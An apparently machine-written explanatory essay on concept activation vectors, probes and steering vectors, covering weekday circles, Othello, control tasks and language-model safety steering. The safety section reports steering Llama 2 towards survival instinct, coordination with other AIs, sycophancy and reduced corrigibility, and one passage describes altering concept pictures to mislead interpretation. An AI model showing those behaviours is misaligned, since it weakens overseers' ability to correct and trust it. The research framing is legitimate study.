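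Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, come closer to a fair sample. They studied LLaVA-Next, a language model that also takes images, and averaged its activations over the tokens of each image. Linear probes on these averages sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, about as well as probes on models built for vision. They then picked 50 pairs of classes at random and used the difference in means for each pair to steer the model's descriptions. Pushing a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. Because the pairs were chosen at random, the results are better evidence for "most" than a hand-picked concept, but only for the kinds of thing ImageNet contains.

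A correct numerical prediction would be stronger evidence that a model uses a direction. Bigelow and colleagues built on Park and colleagues' account to predict how steering combines with examples in the prompt. In their model, both add to the log-odds of a concept. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. However, they chose datasets on which they expected steering to work well.

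Researchers may succeed so often because the concepts that come to mind for a demonstration are probably common ones. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on relations such as country and capital, in which a linear formula predicts the activation of the second item from that of the first. The formula tends to work when the two items often occur together in the training text and to fail when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives.

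### Seven days in a circle

The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each of the 49 combinations of seven days and seven durations. Mistral got 31 right and Llama got 29. In both models, the activations for the seven days lay roughly on a circle, in calendar order.

To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations to points on it. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. GPT-2 had the circle too but got only 8 of 49 right, when guessing would give 7, so finding such a shape doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

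A student could train a CAV for "Monday" on such a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day 51.4 degrees further round. Along Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so the classifier separates Monday from the other days perfectly. But adding Monday's direction once to the activation for Thursday gives a point at 77 degrees, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving one day forward is a rotation, so no fixed vector can do it for every day. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart.

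The circle fits Kim and colleagues' framing, since a linear *g* can produce two numbers for the day instead of one. It breaks the narrower rule that each concept gets one vector. Engels and colleagues themselves call the representation linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the points between the days represent continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they steered the model on sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by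 less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate early-to-late direction, outside the circle's plane, changed it by between one and two hours.

Expressing uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed on the line from the centre through one of the days and moved inwards. This partly restores the ordinary picture, in which each day has a direction, length reflects confidence, and another direction represents the time. Gupta and colleagues warn that a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently, because weekdays have only seven distinct values.

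Other codes have no useful direction. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, store a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion. Suppose the activations for the first position are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and those for the second around a circle of radius 3, both centered at zero. Both groups average to zero, so the difference in means is zero, and no straight line separates them. The activation's length would identify the position every time. These counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis. They don't refute the in-between version, because there are few of them and several involve concepts with an obvious order or cycle.

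### One concept, several directions

A concept with a good direction may have a different one when the prompt changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in four language models. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They then computed function vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that most affect the answer. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal.

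They also built what they called concept vectors from heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. The difference was clear when they steered Llama 3.1 70B towards the antonym of "salty" in a prompt with English open questions. The table shows which word or symbol gained the most probability, in percentage points.

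| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English open questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French open questions | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly captured the format of a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but across all tests their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors from the matching format. So a direction shared across formats does seem to exist, but the model doesn't mainly rely on it to do the task. A CAV comes from a classifier rather than from selected attention heads, so these numbers don't apply directly to CAVs, but there is a similar risk. A student who builds an "honesty" vector from multiple-choice questions could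 easily end up with a vector for the multiple-choice format instead.

Rajaram and colleagues found a similar difference between words and pictures. When they added steering vectors for ImageNet classes to the image tokens, vectors made from photographs worked well, but those made from the class names worked no better than random vectors.

### A procedure that always returns an answer

Students learn from TCAV to picture a concept as a direction. This is correct for many concepts in many models, and students need it to follow most work on probes and steering. But the textbooks present it as a step in a procedure, and that procedure returns a vector for stripes, for a position stored in onion layers, and even for 50 random photographs. A student who only follows the steps will therefore never see the linear representation hypothesis fail.

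Held-out accuracy reveals the problems in the onion and random-photograph examples, but not in the weekday example, where the classifier for "Monday" is perfect and the vector still steers Thursday to the wrong day. It reveals the problem in the bracket example only if the held-out examples come in a different format from the training ones. An instructor could show the weekday problem by giving students seven points on a circle, having them find a CAV for each day, and then asking for a single vector that turns any day into the next.

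## Experiments on when concept vectors and probes mislead

A CAV comes from a classifier that separates two sets of pictures, but in a large layer a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets. For example, three points on a sheet of paper can be labelled "striped" or "plain" in eight ways, and unless the points lie on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels in all eight. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways. If they are the corners of a square, a line can separate the labels in 14 of these, and fails only when opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

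Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the count for any number of points and dimensions. For *p* points in *n* dimensions, a linear classifier can separate this share of the possible labellings:

share = [C(*p* − 1, 0) + C(*p* − 1, 1) + … + C(*p* − 1, *n*)] / 2ᵖ⁻¹

Here C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. The points have to be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, as far as the number of dimensions allows. For 100 pictures the formula gives:

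| Neurons in the layer | Share of labellings a linear classifier can separate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | under 0.01% |
| 40 | 3.5% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 60 | 99% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

A textbook concept set has about 50 striped pictures and 50 random ones, and the layer usually has thousands of neurons, so the classifier will fit the set perfectly, even with shuffled labels. A perfect fit means more with more examples. According to the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, the share of possible labelings of 10,000 examples that a linear classifier can separate rises from about 2% at 4,900 neurons to about 98% at 5,100. With 4,096 neurons, it could almost never separate arbitrary labels on that many examples.

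### Memory or information

Accuracy on held-out pictures is the usual check, but small concept sets make it imprecise. With 25 held-out pictures, random guessing gets 17 or more right about 5% of the time, so 68% accuracy is weak evidence.

Held-out accuracy can also mislead when the test examples share something with the training examples, which is very common in language. A probe that labels "dog" as a noun in a new sentence may be using part-of-speech information in the activation, or it may be identifying the word and applying the label it learned for that word in training.

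Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memory. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every training and test sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and recall its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

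The experiment used 45 part-of-speech tags and the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. All figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

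The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large non-linear one can learn random tags almost as well as grammatical ones. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so choosing a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly failed to make the non-linear probes more selective.

Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to recognise there. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as materials.

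*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but must always have the same tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on these random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own probe got 74% of them right and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The control task is easier for any probe when the activation clearly identifies the word, so low selectivity may partly reflect the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and claims that this needs less tuning of the probe.

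I think the control task is still useful as long as it matches the shortcut the probe might take.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every activation at a given position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled-label control, so they were detecting more than position.

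*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. It also matters which inputs share a label. If every example got its own random label, a probe could learn nothing that applied to new examples, and the control would show only that guessing gives chance accuracy. For pictures, one could take several crops of each photograph and give each photograph's crops the same random label. Accuracy on new crops of the same photographs would then show how much the probe gains by recognising photographs.

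TCAV's random sets also serve as a baseline made from arbitrary data. But a control task measures how well the probe can memorise, whereas TCAV's significance test checks whether the class score responds to a direction more consistently than chance would explain. A CAV may therefore pass this test even if it can't detect stripes in a new photograph, and an accurate stripes probe may fail it because the class doesn't depend on stripes.

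### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. The best example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li (not the Li who wrote the textbook chapter), Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

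Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error in the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. The untrained network was an important baseline because always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, and the probes' 20.4% error would have looked like a success compared with that figure alone.

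Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was linear after all. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so the right probe labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why this suits a model that predicts moves for black and white in turn. Linear probes with these labels worked even on a single-layer model.

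Changing the labels matters so much because a disc's colour depends on two facts together:

| | Disc is "mine" | Disc is "yours" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Black to move** | black | white |
| **White to move** | white | black |

Opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ, so no straight line can separate the two classes. A linear probe therefore can't combine the two facts, although a non-linear probe can. The error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong 23.5% of the time. In the trained networks, the linear probes' errors ranged from 20.4% to 24.3%.

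Suppose a student had collected only positions with black to move. "Black" and "mine" would be the same label, and a linear probe for "black" could be nearly perfect on held-out positions of the same kind. With white to move, the probe would misclassify white discs as black. Held-out examples can reveal this error only if they vary in ways the training examples didn't.

TCAV's significance test wouldn't reveal the bad labels either. With both players' turns in the concept set, a "black" CAV would probably have no consistent effect on any move's score. The test would then find no significant effect, and a student could easily conclude that the model ignores the discs. The solution is to try other labels, especially when a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails. With the better labels, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also control the model's moves with simple vector arithmetic, so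 the choice of labels mattered for steering as well as probing.

### Noise from the random pictures

TCAV's test is designed to account for the variation from drawing different random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, so using four times as many examples roughly halves the typical error. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models, with 10 to 300 random examples, showed the same trend.

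They still recommend averaging over several runs to make a TCAV score more stable. Someone who wants a stable direction, for example to steer a model, should instead use as many random examples as possible and take the difference in means, which was the most stable method for a given amount of computing.

Adding more random pictures can't correct for unrepresentative concept pictures, because every run uses the same concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that two sets of examples for the same concept can give quite different CAVs. The significance test won't detect this, but a student can check for it by collecting a second set of concept pictures from another source and comparing the results.

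### Layers that disagree

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested CAVs on ImageNet and on Elements, a set of artificial images. They controlled the shape, colour, texture and position of every object in Elements, so they could decide which concepts defined each class.

In one Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The CAVs were more than 93% accurate on test pictures in every layer, so poor classifiers don't explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity.

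Even splits between positive and negative layers were uncommon. Nicolson and colleagues scored each concept-class pair from 0, for an even split, to 1, when all layers had the same sign. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. But 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign from the rest.

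The chain rule from calculus explains how this can happen. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the CAVs in two layers, and let **J** be the matrix that turns a tiny change in the first layer's activation into the resulting change in the second. The sensitivity in the first layer is then

*S*₁ = ∇*h*₂ · (**J***v*₁)

where ∇*h*₂ is the gradient in the second layer. The sensitivity there is *S*₂ = ∇*h*₂ · *v*₂. The two are certain to have the same sign only if **J***v*₁ points along *v*₂, and **J** changes from image to image. Nicolson and colleagues also searched directly for a second vector with the same effect as the "striped" CAV from an earlier layer, and even the best one they found didn't match it exactly.

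Both scores can therefore be correct, since they measure different things. The significance test can't resolve the disagreement because it examines one layer at a time, and both results may pass. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, which exposes a disagreement but doesn't show which layer's result to trust.

### Directions that carry more than their label

Concepts that occur together can also share a direction. In one version of the Elements dataset, every red object was a triangle. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on this version to recognise several classes, including "striped triangles", a class defined without reference to colour. Red still got a high TCAV score for that class, but not in the version where colours and shapes were independent.

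They argue that the network probably wasn't using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. This isn't conclusive, because if only triangles are red, a network could use redness as evidence of a triangle without ever making a mistake. A better test would be to show the network a striped red square. If the network classified it as a striped triangle, the high score for red would have correctly indicated that the network uses red.

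The significance test doesn't help with entangled concepts, since the red CAV points partly towards triangles whichever random pictures the user picks. The proposed solution is to calculate the cosine similarity between the CAVs for related concepts and look for unexpected values. These comparisons also showed that CAVs for different colours tend to point away from each other, so moving towards "red" also means moving away from "blue" and "green".

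A CAV can pick up position in the same way. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's grid into one long vector, so each location has its own entries. If all the striped objects are on the left of the pictures, the CAV represents something like "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues fold the CAV back into its grid and map where it is sensitive by measuring the length of the vector at each location. The significance test would not detect the problem, because a CAV for stripes on the left can have a consistent effect. Flipping some of the example pictures can reduce the bias.

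CAVs can depend on where a concept appears in an image. This is a weakness, but it can also be used to test whether a network treats locations differently. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs for stripes on the right often didn't differ from random ones. The scores correctly showed that the network treated the two sides differently.

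In their most worrying case, they trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for 12 signs that doctors use, with 70 pictures per concept and 30 random sets. Many TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular or atypical features favoured the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. But with random pictures as negative examples, the CAVs for these signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. A student following the textbook would have seen significant, consistent and medically sensible scores from classifiers that were often little better than guessing.

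Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were pictures without the sign. But the CAV for regular blood vessel structures was more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the shared negative examples caused this, and concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support a meaningful TCAV score. Both CAVs may have mostly represented whether blood vessels were visible. Training regular structures directly against irregular ones would remove this common component.

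### Directions that lean away from the concept

A classifier's direction can also differ from the concept's because the classifier cancels unrelated variation in the layer. To measure how much this matters in real networks, Pahde and colleagues stamped a time on some skin photographs and brightened some hand X-rays. They could then compare the activations of the same picture with and without the added concept.

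In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern-CAV, here the difference in means, was closer than the usual CAV to the true average change caused by adding a concept. The usual CAV separated the two groups better. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-CAV by design, since that average change is itself a difference in means.

The first of two more informative tests used artificial birds, with one body part defining each class, so a network had to use that part. TCAV scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with pattern-CAVs, but in only one with the usual CAVs. However, every concept in this test mattered, so it couldn't show whether a method finds effects where there are none.

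In the second, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore an unwanted concept by penalising the square of their sensitivity to it, (∇*h* · *v*)². One network had based 62% of its decision on the area around the stamped time, according to a method that divides the credit for a prediction among pixels. Retraining with the usual CAV reduced that share to 55%, and retraining with the pattern-CAV reduced it to 26%. The gains were much smaller in the other two networks. In one of them, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on pictures with the stamp from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean pictures from 84% to 76%.

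TCAV's significance test can't detect this error, because the unrelated variation is present in every run and tilts every CAV similarly. Pattern-CAVs are a good way to fix the error in TCAV and when correcting a network, but Pahde and colleagues still recommend the usual classifier for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. They leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Concept pictures that someone has altered

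The mistakes described so far were accidental, but someone could also cause them on purpose. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, did this by slightly altering the concept pictures, without changing the network or the pictures it classifies. These alterations could make a relevant concept, such as scales for snakes, look much less important, or make corgis appear to matter for recognising honeycomb. They also worked moderately well on networks other than the one used to design them.

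Brown and Kvinge checked their results with 70 different sets of random pictures, and the effect persisted. The significance test gives the most false confidence in this situation, because every repeat uses new random pictures but the same altered concept pictures. Held-out accuracy may not help either if the held-out pictures come from the same altered collection. Brown and Kvinge argue that safety-critical systems need to secure the interpretation process as well as the model. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with concept pictures from an independent source.

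### Encoded and used

Even an accurate probe trained on good labels shows only that an activation contains information, not that the network uses it. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as well as a probe on ELMo itself. The untrained network had never learned to use grammar, so the probe's success can't have depended on the network doing so.

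Li and colleagues tested directly whether their Othello model uses its representation of the board. They adjusted an activation until the non-linear probe classified one disc as a different colour, then let the model continue. The predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. The adjustment guaranteed the probe's new output but not the change in moves, so that change is evidence that the model uses the representation. They had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer because those layers also draw on earlier information that still describes the original board.

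TCAV goes beyond correlation because its sensitivity is zero whenever the later layers don't use a direction, no matter how well a probe can read the concept. This gives TCAV an advantage over a probe alone.

However, the causal claim is about the direction, and the experiments on entangled concepts and diverging CAVs show that the direction may not match its label. The claim is also about what would happen if the activations changed, not what produced the network's actual predictions. Suppose a zebra logit is 2 × stripes + 3 × snow, and none of the zebra photographs contains snow. Snow gets a TCAV score of 1, the maximum, and would probably pass the significance test, even though it contributed nothing to the predictions. Testing whether a concept did contribute requires removing it from the activations in which it occurs and seeing whether the output changes.

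## Probing and steering language models for safety

When researchers probe or steer a language model for safety, the concept is usually a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, or a property of a statement, such as being false.

### Building a vector from pairs of answers

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a standard method for making steering vectors. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses it to make vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, a language model from Meta. The paper's examples are multiple-choice questions. In one, the developers say they would like the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents. Answering "yes" (A) rather than "no" (B) counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes from developers.

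The method has four steps:

1. Run each question through the model twice, once ending with the letter of the target answer and once with the other letter.
2. Record one layer's activation at the letter each time, and subtract the second activation from the first.
3. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is the steering vector *v*.
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add α*v* to the same layer's activation at every token after the prompt.

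The vector is a difference in means. Pairing the examples improves on TCAV's random pictures because whatever the two versions of a question share, such as its topic, cancels out. The answer letters don't cancel unless the target answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. If it were always A, the vector would mostly represent the difference between the two letters.

The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter (13B) version gave to the answer matching each behaviour, on 50 new questions. The last column shows the results with no vector, only a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to show the behaviour.

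| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
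| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell slightly whether Panickssery and colleagues added or subtracted the vector.

The results differed when the model wrote its own answers. GPT-4 rated answers from the 7B version on a ten-point scale. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the average sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26, but adding the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62. The two tests used models of different sizes, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, someone who wants to change what a model writes should test the vector on written answers.

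A student who knows TCAV will rightly expect to collect two contrasting sets of examples and compare layers. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The student might wrongly expect a vector to be useful only in the layer it came from. The layer-13 vectors also worked when added at other layers, sometimes better than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so neighbouring layers can represent the same concept with similar directions. The layers of a convolutional network usually have no such shared space.

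### How hard to push

Large values of α lower the quality of the text. Panickssery and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human readers noticed the decline, so the team used only a limited range of α values.

Even a multiplier of 1 can worsen a model's general performance. The paper tests the steered 13B model on questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with two possible answers per question. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With the various vectors, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The paper describes this as no significant effect, but the lowest score is almost half the way from the unsteered score down to guessing. That score came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is what a developer would do to reduce hallucination.

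A fixed push also ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a major limitation of CAA. Suppose a model refuses when its activation is above 2 along the refusal direction. If one request starts at −1 and another at 1.5, adding 2 brings them to 1 and 3.5, so the model refuses only the second. An alternative is to clamp the activation, setting its value along the direction to a chosen number regardless of where it started.

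Published values of α are also hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common length and multiply by numbers like 1 or 2. Other researchers measure α in standard deviations of the activations, or as a multiple of the largest value seen in a dataset.

TCAV gives students no practice in choosing the steering strength α. They will correctly expect a positive sensitivity to mean that a small enough push along the concept vector has the intended effect, but they will have to find out by experiment how far they can push before the text becomes incoherent.

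### Steering with a probe's weights

A student who has trained a CAV already has a direction and may want to add it to a model's activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) tested how much this could improve LLaMA-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract answers based on common misconceptions.

"Inference-Time Intervention: Eliciting Truthful Answers from a Language Model" first trains a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes do no better than chance, but the best is right on 83.3% of held-out examples. The paper then selects the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in its main setting, and shifts each one's output along a "truthful" direction for every token the model generates.

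The shift is α times the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The best α was often 15 or 20, which moves the activations far outside their normal range.

The score in the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Without the second factor, a model could get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". The last column measures how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary web text.

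| Direction | Truthful × informative | Change on web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without labels for which are true. The probe weights, which a TCAV user would call the CAV, improved the score by about 4 points, while the difference in means improved it by about 12.

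The difference in means also changed the model's behaviour on web text more than four times as much as the probe weights did, so the two directions weren't compared at equal levels of side effects. But Li and colleagues searched for the best α for each direction separately, so a larger α for the probe weights would probably not have matched the difference in means. The result fits the mathematical argument that a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel unrelated variation, which helps with reading a concept but not with adding it.

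As the steering strength α increased, the score rose and then fell, because the model began to give truthful but unhelpful answers. The directions transferred to some extent to three other sets of questions, where multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points with no further tuning.

The probes were still very useful for choosing where to steer. Shifting every head instead of the selected ones gave only 35.4%. A student trained on TCAV would be right to compare probe accuracy across locations, as Kim and colleagues did across layers, but the most accurate probe's weights are not necessarily the best vector to add.

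### Truth directions that change with the sentence

A truth probe used for safety has to work on statements unlike those in its training data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examines this problem in the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China". It cites earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), which found that some existing truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

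*The Geometry of Truth* first looks for where LLaMA-2-13B stores information about truth. It uses two prompts, one ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and the other with Toronto in place of Chicago. It copies activations from the true prompt into the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to answer "TRUE". The activations that had this effect included a group on the statement's last word and full stop. This is a stronger basis for choosing a layer and token than probe accuracy, because it shows that those activations affect the answer.

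At this position, true and false statements separated clearly within each dataset, but the direction separating them sometimes differed between datasets. In a middle layer of the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. For "larger than" and "smaller than", the two directions were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model. In the 13B model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements would tend to label true "smaller than" statements as false and false ones as true.

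Marks and Tegmark suggest that a dataset can mix truth with another feature, such as how closely two words are associated. Suppose the model stores both:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing is in China | 1 | 1 |
| Beijing is in France | −1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in France | 1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in China | −1 | 1 |

The difference in means is (2, 2) for the two plain statements and (2, −2) for the two negated statements. These directions are at right angles, and a probe using (2, 2) gives both negated statements a score of zero. If the model stores association three times as strongly, the direction for the plain statements becomes (2, 6). "Beijing is not in France", now at (1, −3), gets a score of 2 − 18 = −16, so the probe classifies it as false, and it classifies "Beijing is not in China" as true.

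Training on all four statements solves the problem here, because association then averages out and leaves (2, 0). Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on plain and negated statements together for this reason. They built a dataset of 10,000 texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely word and make no factual claim, to test whether a supposed truth probe is detecting probable text instead. This is a little like a control task, but for one specific shortcut.

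One study compared several ways of finding the direction by using each one to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference in means classified new statements about as accurately as the other probes, but its direction changed the model's answers more. Two sets of experiments, using different data and interventions, therefore support using the difference in means to change how a model handles true and false statements.

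A student used to TCAV would know to choose examples carefully, and might make sure that the true and false statements cover the same cities. That wouldn't help with the negation problem, because association would still match truth in every plain statement. The training data need some statements in which association and truth don't match.

### Five hundred concepts and a plain prompt

The studies of CAA and truthfulness covered only a few behaviours. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They had 144 short training examples for each concept. Half of these expressed the concept, and another language model wrote that half.

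In the detection test, each method had to pick out texts that contained the concept. Some negative examples were made deliberately hard by using a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For each concept, each steering method used the strength that had worked best on a separate set of instructions.

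| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both detection and steering. It was the only steering vector to come anywhere near prompting or fine-tuning. The linear probe and the difference in means were equally good at detection, within the margin of error, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference in means. For every vector method, steering more strongly also made the model worse at following the instruction.

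A survey of more than 130 papers seems to contradict the result for prompting. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that alter a model's representations tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning.

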